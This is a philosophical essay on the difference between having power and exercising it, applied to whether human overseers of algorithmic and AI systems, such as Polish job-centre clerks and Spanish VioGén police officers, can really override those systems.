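# Power as Capacity and Power as Exercise: The Exercise Fallacy and the Measurement of Human Oversight

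## Having power, using it and having the means

The exercise fallacy is the mistake of equating power with its use, so that unused power counts as no power. The political theorist Peter Morriss, following the philosopher Anthony Kenny, argued that power is an ability, which a person can have without ever using it. The related vehicle fallacy equates power with whatever gives it, such as money, weapons, legal authority or staff. Both mistakes matter in practice today because governments and companies rely on people who may correct or stop an AI system but hardly ever do.

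A clerk in a Polish job centre held such a post between 2014 and 2019. A computer scored each unemployed person on 24 items, eight from the registration form and the rest from an interview, and recommended one of three profiles. The profile determined what help the person could apply for. Job centres in practice offered little to people in the third profile, which covered about 30% of the unemployed. The clerk could accept or refuse the recommendation. *Poland*, by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, cites early statistics showing that clerks refused just under 1 in 100 recommendations. The scoring formula was simple arithmetic and would not count as AI today, but an official who works with a modern AI system is in much the same position. Did the clerk have power over who got help?

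The question conflates the clerk's power, her use of it and her means. Her power, if she had any, was the ability to make sure that a person whom the formula had put in the wrong group ended up in the right one. She exercised that power each time she did so. Her means included the rule that gave her the last word, the button on the screen, her training, the minutes she had for each case and perhaps a supervisor who would back her up. A clerk who has the button may have no idea when to press it, and a clerk who is an excellent judge of cases may go a month without finding anything to correct.

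It also matters what someone has the power to do. Nearly anyone can refuse a profile, since that takes one click. But a clerk can refuse only the wrong profiles if they can tell which ones are wrong. When people ask whether an official really controls a machine's decisions, they usually mean this harder task. Here, the ability to do it is called override capacity, which means that the responsible people can override an output when it calls for it, even if no output ever does.

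### Dispositions and abilities

Some ordinary properties show themselves only sometimes. Sugar in a sealed jar is soluble even if it never meets water. Philosophers call solubility a disposition, meaning a property defined by what would happen under certain conditions. Gilbert Ryle, whose book *The Concept of Mind* (1949) made dispositions central to the philosophy of mind, wrote that glass "may be brittle without ever being shivered". Alston (1971) quotes and examines this passage in *Dispositions and Occurrences*.

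The simplest analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) is that a thing is disposed to do M in conditions C if and only if it would do M if C obtained. Sugar is therefore disposed to dissolve in water if it would dissolve when put there, even if no one ever puts it there. Rudolf Carnap, who belonged to a school that hoped to define scientific terms through observation, tried to avoid the word "would". His rule was that if someone puts a thing into water, then it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. This leaves undecided whether anything that is never put into water is soluble. Carnap accepted this gap, but many other philosophers found it deeply unsatisfactory. Judging power only by its use leaves the same gap, because we can't tell whether an official has a power that they have had no occasion to use.

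The word "would" also raises difficulties. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material would not break when struck. Many philosophers hold that the glass is as fragile as ever and that the packing merely masks its fragility. Others, including Sungho Choi, reply that the wrapped glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without the packing. The dispute is partly about how to describe the case, but on either description the obstacle lies outside the glass, and removing it would change what happens. Similarly, a manager who punishes every correction is an external obstacle to a competent clerk.

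Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) defines an ability as a power that relates an agent to an action, which distinguishes it from a disposition such as solubility. By this definition, speaking French is an ability but understanding French is not, because understanding a sentence is not typically an action. The best-known analysis replaces the outside condition used in the analysis of dispositions with an attempt, so that a person has the ability to do A if and only if she would do A if she tried. Philosophers have raised many objections to this account of ability, but it shows why not doing something is weak evidence of being unable to do it. If a lump stays whole in hot water, the condition for dissolving has been met, so we have strong evidence that the lump is not sugar. But a person who can raise her arm may not try to. A clerk who accepted a profile may likewise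 never have tried to do anything else, and may have had no reason to.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also distinguishes abilities in ways that apply directly to officials. A trained tennis player at the service line, with racquet and ball in hand, has the specific ability to serve because nothing prevents her from serving. When she is miles from any court, she has only the general ability. A clerk who knows the work well but has a full waiting room and two minutes for each person may likewise have only the general ability to catch errors. General abilities also vary in range, since one player can serve in almost any weather and another only in still air. Similarly, a clerk may catch a glaring error on a quiet morning but miss it, or any subtler one, on most other days.

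Control matters as well. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll a six in a thin sense, but nobody would call that a skill. Alfred Mele, a philosopher of action, calls the richer kind of ability, in which the agent has some control over the result, an intentional ability. A clerk who refused one profile in a hundred at random would correct a few mistakes but also spoil some correct profiles. In the statistics, she would look just like a colleague who refused one in a hundred after careful thought.

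### Power studied through decisions

American political scientists of the 1950s and 1960s nevertheless had good reasons to study power through its use. The sociologists C. Wright Mills and Floyd Hunter had described small elites that ran the country or a city. In *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958), Robert Dahl objected that such a claim can take a form that makes it "virtually impossible to disprove". If the visible leaders turn out not to rule, a believer can suppose that hidden leaders stand behind them, and if those don't rule either, that others stand behind those. Dahl proposed looking at particular decisions to see who got their way, and he complained that neither Mills nor Hunter had seriously examined "an array of specific cases" (quoted by the sociologist G. William Domhoff). Decisions leave minutes, votes and witnesses that other scholars can check, so a theory about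 who rules can be shown to be false. Domhoff is more critical and thinks Dahl turned a dispute about substance into one that only looked methodological. Dahl's 1957 definition, reproduced in Who Rules America?'s *Studying Power*, was that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. The word "can" describes an ability, but the decisions Dahl proposed to study were uses of that ability, and critics such as Steven Lukes later argued that observed decisions leave out a great deal of power.

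Dahl's worry about claims that nothing could refute also applies to human oversight of machines. If a ministry answers every criticism with "our staff could always have stepped in", its claim can't be refuted by showing how many of the machine's recommendations the staff accepted. Anyone who holds that power is an ability therefore needs to say what evidence would show that it is missing.

### Oversight, overrides and automation bias

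Human oversight refers to arrangements that let people monitor an AI system and correct, reverse or stop what it does. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) define it similarly in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and note that the European Union's AI Act treats it as a main safeguard against risk. An override is a human decision that replaces, reverses or stops an AI system's output or action. The Polish clerk who refused a profile and chose another overrode the system. An engineer who halts a program halfway through a job also overrides it.

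Oversight takes two forms. In one, a person approves each output and nothing takes effect until she agrees. The Polish clerk worked this way, and so does a programmer whose AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) asks permission before it changes a file. In the other, the system acts by itself while a person watches and steps in when something goes wrong. The two forms differ in what happens if the person does nothing. When each output needs her approval, the work stops, and the danger is that she clicks without paying attention to get it moving again. The action goes ahead if she is only monitoring, so she has to notice the trouble in time to step in.

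Approval produces a record of every acceptance, so an auditor can at least compare the number of refusals with a known total. Monitoring leaves a record only when someone intervenes, so a log with no interventions looks the same whether the overseer was attentive or nobody was watching. Neither form guarantees attention. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who face repeated permission requests stop looking closely at what they approve. They also describe AI agents that produce intermediate steps faster than overseers can meaningfully review them.

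Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or the absence of an alarm, without adequate checking. A clerk shows it when she approves a recommendation she would have found to be wrong if she had looked at the file, and a person at a monitoring desk shows it when she does not look because no alarm has sounded. A related effect is anchoring: people agree more readily with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Agreeing with a machine that happens to be right is different from both. Automation bias is a failure to check adequately, and a clerk who never checks will still have no errors on her record until the system makes a mistake.

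Automation bias also exposes a weakness in the "would if she tried" formula. A clerk who would correct any wrong profile if she tried satisfies the formula, even if she has come to trust the screen so completely that she no longer thinks to try. Few people would rely on her as a safeguard, so override capacity has to include noticing that something is wrong as well as being able to act on it.

### Two quick answers

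The fact that the clerk almost never used her power does not show that she had none. Campaigners have made this inference about VioGén, a system Spanish police use to estimate the risk that a woman's partner or former partner will attack her again. Eticas Foundation's *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* argues that because officers may raise the score but keep it in 95% of cases, "it is the system that decides". AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces the figure to a 2014 study, and The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that officials still put it at about 95%. Even if the figure is exactly right, it does not show that the system decides. An officer who studied every file and agreed with the score 95% of the time would produce the same percentage as one who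 never read past the score.

Agreement with a risk score need not come from deference. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann and Fitzpatrick found that caseworkers were unlikely to change their decisions to match a score, but also found no principled resistance to such tools. Workers like these may often agree with the score because their own assessment of the family led them to the same conclusion.

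Counting overrides can also miss power that officials are using. The Polish clerk had to fit a person's own account of the main obstacle to finding work into one of 22 ready-made answers, and Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2018), in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, stress how much discretionary judgement this took. In *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) argue that staff who disliked the algorithm were reluctant to overrule it partly because some worked around it without openly correcting it. A clerk who has learned which answers lead to which profile can settle the outcome before the computer produces a score, and the statistics will then record that she accepted its recommendation.

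The rules gave the clerk the final say, but she needed other means as well to have power over the decision. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if anyone later questioned a change. The software also required clerks to justify in writing any departure from its recommendation, but not a decision to follow it. In many areas the computer in effect made the final decision, while in others clerks treated its result as one part of a wider assessment. Since all the clerks had the same legal authority and the same button, neither can explain why control was real in some offices and nominal in others.

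Spanish police train officers to overrule VioGén when the evidence warrants it. Yet The Star carries a New York Times finding that, in a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom the system had assessed, 55 of the victims had scores of negligible or low risk. Those deaths show that low scores could be badly wrong, but not that an officer had grounds at the time to raise them. Neither the training manual nor the 95% acceptance rate establishes whether an officer could have recognised such an error. An official may therefore have power over the decisions while seldom overriding the system, or lack that power despite having every right to override it.

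## The argument that power is an ability and not its use

In *Will, Freedom and Power* (1975), Anthony Kenny distinguished a power from its exercise and its vehicle. Whisky has the power to make people drunk, the alcohol in it is the vehicle of that power, and the power is exercised when somebody gets drunk. Kenny thought that philosophers had often tried to reduce powers to their exercise or their vehicle. In a passage that Lukes quotes in *Power* (2005), Kenny says that David Hume dismissed the distinction between a power and its exercise as wholly frivolous, and that René Descartes tried to identify all the powers of bodies with their geometrical properties. Kenny adds that people often combine and confuse the two reductions.

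A key in a drawer can still open the front door, so its power to open the door is different from its use. The key has that power partly because of its shape, but the power is not the shape itself, because if a locksmith changes the lock, the key keeps its shape and can no longer open the door.

Peter Morriss applied the distinction to social power in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987). The second edition (2002) adds a long introduction but otherwise makes only small typographical changes, according to the political scientist Keith Dowding. Morriss is probably also the source of the names "exercise fallacy" and "vehicle fallacy". In the passage that Lukes quotes, Kenny wrote of "two different forms of reductionism", not of fallacies. *Power, Capability and Ableness* (Dowding 2008) attributes to Morriss the claim that reducing power to resources is the vehicle fallacy. The change of name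 makes the charge more serious, because it treats a position that a philosopher may defend as simply a mistake.

Lukes finds the exercise fallacy in Dahl and his followers, who equated power with winning disputed decisions. He finds the vehicle fallacy in sociologists who equated power with wealth and status, and in military analysts who equated it with forces and weapons. He points out that the United States had military superiority in Vietnam and in postwar Iraq, and discovered that this was not the same as having power.

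Lukes had himself neglected unused power. In his 1974 essay, which the 2005 book reprints, he criticised Dahl's school for studying only open disputes. He argued that people also exercise power when they keep an issue off the agenda, or when they shape what others want so that no dispute arises. In 2005 he conceded that the essay "focuses entirely on the exercise of power", and only on the power of some people over others. He now preferred to define power as agents' abilities to bring about significant effects, by furthering their own interests or by affecting other people's, for better or worse. In 1974 he had tried to widen the study of power by adding hidden uses to the visible ones, but this still left out unused power, because someone who quietly controls an agenda is using power.

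### The argument step by step

Kenny's distinction and Morriss's application of it amount to this argument:

1. People have abilities at times when they are not using them.
2. If an ability were the same thing as its use, nobody could have it while not using it.
3. So an ability is not the same thing as its use.
4. People can have the usual means to an outcome and still be unable to bring it about.
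5. So an ability is not the same thing as its means.
6. Social power is an ability.
7. So people who never use a power may still have it, and people who have the means may still lack it.

Step 1 is hard to deny. If it were false, a French speaker would lose her ability to speak French every night when she fell asleep and regain it every morning without relearning it.

Step 2 follows from what "the same thing" means, but a defender of Hume could retreat to the weaker claim that people have an ability only if they use it at some time in their lives. That claim is consistent with a sleeping French speaker's being able to speak French, but it fails for two clerks who finish the same training on the same day and are equally good at the work. One meets a wrong profile in her first week and corrects it. The other changes jobs before a wrong profile reaches her desk. On the weaker claim, only the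 first ever had the ability to correct a profile, although the two differ only in the files they happened to receive. Step 3 therefore holds against the weaker claim too.

The American wars support step 4. Dowding accepts that a bare count of resources can mislead, but denies that measuring power by resources is a fallacy, as long as one measures them relative to what others have. Even if Dowding is right, step 5 would still apply to anyone who infers control from the existence of a button or a job title.

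Step 6 is the most disputed. The sociologist Bruno Latour called power a "pliable and empty term" and proposed abandoning it, arguing that a leader's power consists in other people's obedience, which is what needs explaining. The organisation theorist James March found power "a disappointing concept" for building models of how groups choose. Both complaints recall the doctor in Molière who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power". They are partly right, since saying that an officer had the power to raise a risk score does not explain why she left it alone. But explanation is not the only reason to ask about powers. A driver may ask whether the brakes work, for example, to find out whether the car can stop.

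People also differ from opium in a way that strengthens the case for treating unused social power as real. Following Aristotle, Kenny held that human powers are typically two-way powers, which a person can use or not use at will. Fire burns dry wood whenever conditions are right, but a person may have everything she needs to act and still choose not to. The ability to override a machine is a two-way power, so a record with no overrides may reflect a choice not to use it.

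The conclusion in step 7 does not show that unused power is common, and a ministry cannot cite Kenny as evidence that its staff could have stepped in. Non-use can still be evidence of inability. If a hundred occasions plainly called for an override, and the official knew about them and wanted to act, her inaction on all of them would be a strong sign that she could not. Non-use can also be a sign of great power. Lukes describes writers and journalists under authoritarian regimes who censor themselves because they anticipate what the regime would do, so the regime does not need to act. Similarly, a reviewer with a reputation for strictness may reject very little because her colleagues have stopped sending her poor work.

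### Ability and ableness

Morriss draws a distinction close to the one between general and specific abilities. He calls the general kind "ability" and what an agent can do in her actual circumstances "ableness". In a committee of five that decides by majority vote, if four members split two against two on a motion, the fifth can settle it and so has ableness. If three of the four are already in favour, her vote changes nothing and she lacks ableness on that motion. She still has the ability to settle motions on which the others divide evenly, because she keeps her seat and her vote. The other four can vote in 16 different ways, six of which are even splits. If all 16 were equally likely, she could expect to hold the deciding vote on six motions in 16.

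Ableness and ability both refer to potential power. Pansardi (2012), in *Power to and power over*, warns against reading ableness as power in use and ability as power in reserve. The fifth member has ableness before she raises her hand, and would have it even if she abstained.

Lukes finds Morriss's terms rather artificial and writes of "context-bound" and "context-transcending" ability instead. He adds that people's context-bound ability grows as they face fewer obstacles, while their context-transcending ability is greater the more obstacles they could overcome. A manager therefore has two ways to help a clerk who can't catch errors in two minutes per case. In Morriss's terms, giving her ten minutes increases her ableness, whereas training her to spot errors faster increases her ability, which she will still have on the next busy day.

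Others doubt that Morriss's distinction between ability and ableness is sound. The political theorist Brian Barry argued that a voter who happens to hold the deciding vote has power as ableness but not as ability. Dowding (1990), in *Ableness and ability*, replied that such a voter has neither, and that the distinction fails logically, though a similar normative distinction remains important for understanding power and liberty. Committees are an awkward test because whether one member can settle a motion depends on how the others vote. It is easier to separate what a clerk can do in general from what she can do today, because whether she can spot a wrong profile in two minutes depends far more on her and the time limit than on what other people do.

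Pansardi would drop the word "ableness" for another reason. Theorists usually treat power to do something as an ability and power over somebody as a relation between people. Pansardi argues that power to do things also refers to social relations, so the two phrases describe the same social facts from different perspectives. What people are actually able to do among other people is then their power, and it needs no separate word. This view is attractive in the clerk's case because the clerk can change a profile only if her manager lets the change stand and her colleagues act on it.

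Morriss replied that our dependence on one another is an important fact about the world but not part of the concept of power, which is the concept of an ability. Pansardi answered that the relational reading better captures how social and political theorists use the word. *Some reflections on the power to/power over debate* (2017) calls the exchange inconclusive and proposes a position in between. Abizadeh, in *The Grammar of Social Power* (2021), is closer to Morriss. He holds that an agent's social power is a relation between the agent and outcomes, and that not all of it reduces to power over others. The exercise fallacy is a fallacy on either view, since a relation that would let someone get something done can also go unused. But Pansardi's account gives a reason to look beyond the clerk, because testing her eyesight and judgement will not reveal whether her manager reverses every change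 she makes.

Morriss also pointed out in the exchange that someone may be able to do any one of several things without being able to do them all, which matters for anyone who has to check many outputs. A buyer with enough money for one car can buy any car on the forecourt, but not all of them. Likewise, a clerk with twenty spare minutes a day may have time to examine any one file properly, but not every file. She could then have caught any given wrong profile, even though she could not have caught them all.

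### Three reasons for wanting the concept

Morriss was the only author Lukes found who had asked what we need the concept of power for. Hayward and Lukes (2012) return to the question in *Nobody to shoot*, where Lukes calls it excellent and insufficiently addressed. Morriss answers that we talk about power in three contexts, which he calls practical, moral and evaluative.

The practical context is that of dealing with other people. Barry remarked that the powerful people in any society must include those whom the CIA would want to bribe. In a more ordinary case, an unemployed woman who believes that a computer has put her in the wrong group needs to know who can move her. A list of officials' formal powers will help her only partly, because she also needs to know what they can actually do for her, given their situation, and what they might do if pressed.

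In the moral context, people ask about power in order to settle responsibility. Morriss thinks the connection is "essentially negative", in that people can escape responsibility by showing that they lacked the power. An alibi works this way, since someone who was in another city could not have committed the burglary. So does the excuse of an official who could not have prevented a death. These are mostly questions about ableness. A lifeguard can't excuse failing to save a swimmer by saying that most people can't swim well, but she isn't to blame if she was locked in the changing room at the time, however well she swims.

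In the evaluative context, we judge a whole society or set of arrangements. Morriss distinguishes the complaint that people lack the power to meet their own needs from the complaint that they are subject to the power of others. Either can be true without the other, and he thinks it is a mistake to assume that powerless people must be in somebody's power, or that someone must be to blame for their condition. If they would have had more power under different arrangements, that is enough to criticise the existing ones.

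Lukes disagrees with Morriss about responsibility in both the moral and the evaluative context. He thinks that responsibility does more than provide excuses. When we ask who in a society is powerful, we have to decide which of many influences deserve attention, and on his view the powerful are those whom we judge, or can hold, responsible for significant outcomes. In his example of the housing market, many people in large cities can't find decent housing they can afford, partly because renters, lenders, developers and planners pursue their own ends without coordination. To that extent the problem is structural. But landlords who discriminate, officials who take bribes, and politicians who could remedy the problem but don't all have power over the result. Lukes agrees with Morriss that powerlessness is not always the work of the powerful, and calls the contrary assumption "the paranoid fallacy".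 But he doubts that the two complaints can be kept apart. He suggests that when we call powerlessness an injustice and not just bad luck, we do so because we believe somebody could reduce it.

Clarissa Hayward, Lukes's co-author in 2012, would speak of power and domination even where no identifiable actor seems responsible for the constraints people face, while Lukes applies both terms only to agents.

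Morriss has the better starting point for asking whether people can correct a machine. One can find out whether a job centre corrects wrong profiles without first deciding whether the clerks, their managers or the ministry should answer for the failures. Lukes is right that the inquiry should seldom stop there, since the ministry could have given the clerks more time. But it is risky to assume that the person we hold responsible is the one with power. Responsibility may presuppose power, but an organisation can make someone responsible by writing her name on a form, without giving her any power.

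### Testing an ability that nobody is using

The most serious objection to treating power as an ability is Dahl's complaint about claims that nothing could refute. If power can exist unused, anyone can attribute it to anyone. Lukes, by contrast, holds that power is most effective when it is hardest to observe. He proposes that social scientists look for the mechanisms by which hidden power works, for ways to falsify claims about it, and for facts that simpler accounts of power can't explain. If all this fails, he adds, it may only mean that we lack the right tools. That is true, but the same reply could defend a false claim about power.

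We can test an ability by creating the conditions for its use. Anyone who doubts that sugar is soluble, for example, can put a lump in water. *Power*, a chapter by Morriss and Pansardi, likewise treats power as a dispositional concept. Anyone who claims that somebody has power should therefore be able to name the conditions in which it would show. "Our staff could always have stepped in" is too vague to test. A testable claim would be "Our staff would notice most wrong profiles within the five minutes they have for each case", because someone could give them wrong profiles and count how many they notice in that time.

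We can have evidence of an ability without testing it directly. For example, we can infer that a lump of sugar will dissolve because other lumps from the same bag did, or because we know enough chemistry. In the same way, we could judge whether a clerk can catch errors from how similarly trained colleagues did when errors reached them, or from detailed knowledge of what she looks at and how long she takes. Lukes accepts that past exercise is evidence of power and that resources are a clue to where it lies. He objects only to treating either as the power itself. Dowding remarks that for sugar, an empirical demonstration may well be easier than a theoretical one, but that this isn't true of every case in the sciences or social sciences.

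People are also harder to test than sugar, because a clerk who lets a wrong profile through may have missed the error or may not have cared. Her failure is weak evidence of inability unless the tester has given her a reason to act. She may also learn from the trial, or work harder because she knows about it. A trial on a quiet morning is direct evidence only about quiet mornings. Lukes concedes that even when it is clear what power we are asking about, any answer about whether someone has it is fallible until she has used it successfully, because the answer rests on conjectures about situations that have not arisen.

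A successful trial is an exercise of power. Someone who rejects the exercise fallacy can consistently treat the use of a power as evidence that it exists, including use that a tester has arranged.

### "She would succeed if she tried"

The obvious standard for the trial is the familiar formula that a person has an ability if and only if she would succeed if she tried, but Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, call it "almost uncontroversially false". Although Kenny charges Hume with reducing powers to their exercise, Hume also anticipated the formula by defining liberty as a power of acting or not acting according to the will, so that if we choose to move, we may. G. E. Moore gave the formula its modern form in 1912. The counterexamples to it bear directly on how to judge an unused right to override.

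**Masked abilities.** Someone who can do a handstand still has the ability on a rocking boat or when drunk, even though she would fall over if she tried. People also fail without any unusual obstacle. A good golfer misses an easy putt, and a coin slips from the fingers of someone trying to pick it up. Because they tried and failed, the formula implies that they lacked the ability, which is hard to believe of the golfer. A defender of the formula can reply that it concerns only what people can do at a particular moment. Vetter and Jaster point out that this reply implies that everyone who tries something and fails was unable to do it at that moment.

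*Dispositional Abilities* (Whittle 2010) deals with masks by separating "global" from "local" abilities, a contrast close to Morriss's. Sally can sing, but she freezes whenever her aunt is present. She has the global ability to sing, which her aunt's presence masks, but she lacks the local ability to sing in front of her aunt. A local ability of the most specific kind cannot be masked, because its description already includes the obstacle. It is therefore accurate, but not very helpful, to say that an office's clerks can catch errors and that their workload masks this ability, because if the workload is always there, they never have the ableness to catch errors.

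Whittle also gives an example in which the presence of a disposition depends on which object we consider. A pile of uranium is disposed to undergo a chain reaction. When radiation reaches a critical level, a fail-safe mechanism lowers boron rods that absorb it, and the pile and lowered rods together have no such disposition. Similarly, a clerk considered alone may be able to correct a profile even though the clerk, her manager, her software and her queue together cannot. Someone recruiting clerks wants to know what the clerk can do, but an unemployed person depends on what the whole office can do.

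Masks are compatible with the argument that power can exist unused, and even presuppose it, because only an ability that exists can be masked. But they do make a single failed attempt weaker evidence that the ability is missing. A competent clerk can miss an error, just as a good golfer can miss a putt.

**Agents who cannot try.** Betty is in a coma. If she tried to raise her arm, she would no longer be in a coma and would presumably succeed, so by the formula she has the ability to raise it now. A man with a phobia of spiders can't bring himself to touch one. If he tried, it would be because the phobia had gone, and he would succeed. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined a man who is offered a bowl of sweets but has a pathological aversion to the small red ones, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he can't choose to. All three meet the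 formula for having an ability, yet in a plain sense none of them can do what it says they can.

Michael Fara, defending a more careful theory, replies that an ability is a disposition to succeed when one tries, and that nothing is disposed to behave in some way under conditions it cannot be in. A rubber ball nailed to the wall, he argues, is not disposed to bounce when dropped, because nobody can drop it. Betty can't try, so she has no disposition to succeed when she tries. Randolph Clarke objects that salt would then stop being soluble when someone sealed it in an unbreakable container. Kadri Vihvelin, another defender, replies that if the coma leaves the mechanism that moves Betty's arm intact, we may say in some contexts that she is able to raise it and merely unable to try. In others we rightly say that she can't raise it, because raising an arm also takes other dispositions, such as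 those involved in reasoning about what to do and forming an intention. Vetter and Jaster think that this doesn't solve the problem, since the coma could leave those mechanisms intact too and simply keep them from starting. They conclude that, in at least one important sense of "ability", working mechanisms are not enough, and a person must also be able to initiate the action.

This case is a stronger objection to the simple defence of unused power than any mask is. Someone who has never tried may have had no reason to, or she may have been unable to try, and the record looks the same either way. A clerk who is terrified of her supervisor might correct profiles perfectly if she tried, much as the man with the phobia would touch the spider if he tried. If her fear makes her unable to try, pointing out that she never tried does not defend the claim that she has the power. A tester who hands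 her a profile and tells her to look for the mistake will miss this inability, because the instruction supplies the step she can't take on her own.

Kenny described a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in his life and can't do it again. He tried and succeeded, but he does not have the ability to hit the bull. So producing an intended outcome does not prove that someone has the power to produce it, nor does the outcome's absence prove that they lack it. Whittle contrasts such flukes with a jumper who fails to clear five feet in almost all circumstances but clears it reliably in one fortunate set. The jumper has a real, though very local, ability because the jumper succeeds whenever those circumstances recur.

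Kenny's example with playing cards is even closer to the clerk's position. If a pack is face down, I can pick out a card that is either red or black on request, but I can't pick out a red one on request or a black one on request. Similarly, a clerk who can't judge files can refuse a profile that is either right or wrong, but she can't refuse a wrong one on request. Suppose 500 of 10,000 profiles are wrong and two clerks each refuse 100. The first chooses at random, so on average she catches five wrong profiles and raises 95 false alarms (overrides of correct outputs). The second refuses only wrong profiles and catches 100. Both override 1% of the profiles, but the first catches on average 1% of the errors and the second catches 20%.

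Romy Jaster's own theory defines ability in terms of such proportions. In the simplified version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person has an ability if and only if she succeeds in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to. This accounts for both the golfer, who misses occasionally, and the darts player, who nearly always misses. It also suits measurement, because a tester can estimate a proportion from repeated trials. But someone still has to decide which situations are relevant and what proportion is high enough. Whittle notes that what counts as being able to run fast in the playground differs from what counts at the Olympics. Similarly, catching 20% of errors might be adequate in a system that recommends films but disastrous in one that assesses danger to life. Like the simpler formula, the theory can also overrate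 a clerk who never thinks to check, unless the relevant situations include every wrong output, even those she doesn't suspect.

**Abilities that vanish when triggered.** A live wire is disposed to conduct electricity when someone touches it. Suppose a safety device would cut the current at the first touch. The wire is live now, but it would not conduct if touched. Philosophers call such a disposition finkish. The case counts against any theory that equates a disposition with what would happen if the trigger occurred, because the trigger removes the disposition.

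A right to override can be finkish too. An official might be entitled to stop a system at any time but have a manager who would cancel her access as soon as she tried. She has the skill and, until she tries, the legal authority. Clarke argues of such cases that if something would prevent an agent from acting should she try, and neither its presence nor its effect is up to her, then it isn't up to her whether she exercises her capacity. Fara, Vihvelin and others who treat abilities as dispositions can answer that the official keeps the general ability and lacks only the specific one. In Morriss's terms, she has ability without ableness. That may be a fair account of her professional competence, but people who rely on her to stop the system need her to have the specific ability as well.

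Whether the official has the power to stop the system depends on when the manager withdraws her access. If he cancels it before the override takes effect, she never had that power in those circumstances. If he lets the first override stand and removes her afterwards, she had the power to stop the system once. An official who expects to be removed after one override has good reason to save it for a catastrophe, and will let smaller errors pass that she could have corrected. Her record would contain no overrides in either case, and a tester could not tell the cases apart by reading her job description. The tester has to follow one override through to its effect and then try another later.

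The opposite arrangement can also fool a tester. Vetter and Jaster mention a dead wire with a device that switches it on when touched, so that it conducts whenever anyone checks. An office that brings in extra staff and clears the queue on the day of an announced inspection does the same thing. Its clerks would catch the errors they are given that day, and the inspector would credit them with an ableness that they lack for the rest of the year.

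## What rules, roles and staffing show about oversight

Documents give a less direct view of oversight than tests of staff at work, though tests can also mislead. A policy may give staff the final decision, an organisation chart may name the reviewers, certificates may show that they took a course, and a budget may show how many there are. Bauer (2026) points out in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that outsiders can observe procedures like these, but not the capability that the procedures are supposed to produce. How much these documents can establish depends on what a person needs in order to override an AI system.

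### What a person needs in order to override

A human overseer needs the authority to change the AI system's output. She also needs information about the case and what the system has done with it, the skill to see from that information that the output is wrong, and enough time to use that skill. She must be willing to act, and her override must take effect, so that the applicant or patient receives her decision. More generally, the system must obey stop commands.

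Suppose a bank uses an AI system to decide loan applications, and a loan officer reviews the refusals. She meets all the conditions except that every night a faulty data transfer replaces her decisions with the system's original ones, so she changes what her screen shows without affecting who gets a loan. If the bank repairs the transfer but hides the applicants' payslips from her, she can reverse any refusal but can't tell which ones rest on a misread salary. If it shows her the payslips but cuts her time from twenty minutes to thirty seconds, she can't read them properly. If it restores her time but pays her by the number of files she closes, she may see the mistake and let it stand.

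Each version lacks only one condition. An auditor who counted the conditions met would give the office with the faulty transfer five out of six, although that office can't correct any refusals. Strengths elsewhere don't make up for a missing condition, so more training would not help the loan officer while the transfer keeps erasing her decisions.

### Two frameworks for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the aim of reducing risk and ask what it requires of the person who oversees a system. They arrive at four conditions:

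- Causal power means that she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives her only a "pseudo-option", and so does an office that ignores whatever she enters.
- Epistemic access means that she knows enough to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it. She doesn't need perfect knowledge.
- Self-control means that she can decide on any course of action open to her and carry it through. Someone who is severely short of sleep may lack it. So may someone who watches a fleet of driverless vehicles, if the job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander.
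- Fitting intentions means that she wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees a university's admissions system could instead use his position to override it whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

Sterz and colleagues leave competence off their list because a competent person is, roughly, one who knows what to do and can do it, and the other conditions already cover both. They also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make someone morally responsible. An effective overseer is therefore a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. As on Morriss's view, the loan officer whose decisions vanish overnight is not to blame for the refusals. The racist is fully responsible for what he does to the applicants.

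*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervention. To monitor a system, people must have access to the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need what the framework calls capability: authority, skill, willingness, an accurate understanding of the situation and coordination with anyone who shares the job. The intervention must also be feasible, meaning it is available at the time, addresses the risk and does not involve too much effort, expense or delay.

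Separating the three steps of monitoring helps locate a failure. A radiologist might miss an AI system's error because the software doesn't show how uncertain the system was, because she overlooks the uncertainty figure on a crowded screen, or because she misunderstands it. A better display could help her find the figure, but she might need training to understand it.

The two frameworks cover all six conditions, but group them differently:

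| Condition | Sterz and colleagues | Gaube and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Causal power | Capability |
| Information | Epistemic access | Availability of information |
| Skill | Mainly epistemic access | Detection and interpretation of information; capability |
| Time | Epistemic access and, in extreme cases, causal power | Availability and detection of information; feasibility |
| Willingness | Fitting intentions | Capability |
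| An override that takes effect | Causal power | Feasibility |

The most important disagreement is about willingness. Gaube and colleagues make it part of the capacity to intervene, so on their account unwillingness makes an overseer less capable. Sterz and colleagues would say that an unwilling overseer could reduce the risk but won't. The Sterz account fits better with Kenny's idea of a two-way power. A clerk who leaves a wrong profile alone because she wants to go home early has the power to correct it and chooses not to. But if she is too afraid of her supervisor even to try, she lacks self-control as Sterz and colleagues define it.

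The distinction matters for blame and for the remedy, since the frightened clerk may need protection and the lazy one supervision. But neither clerk helps an unemployed person with the wrong profile. So although willingness is not strictly part of a person's power, anyone who wants to know whether they can rely on her has to check it too.

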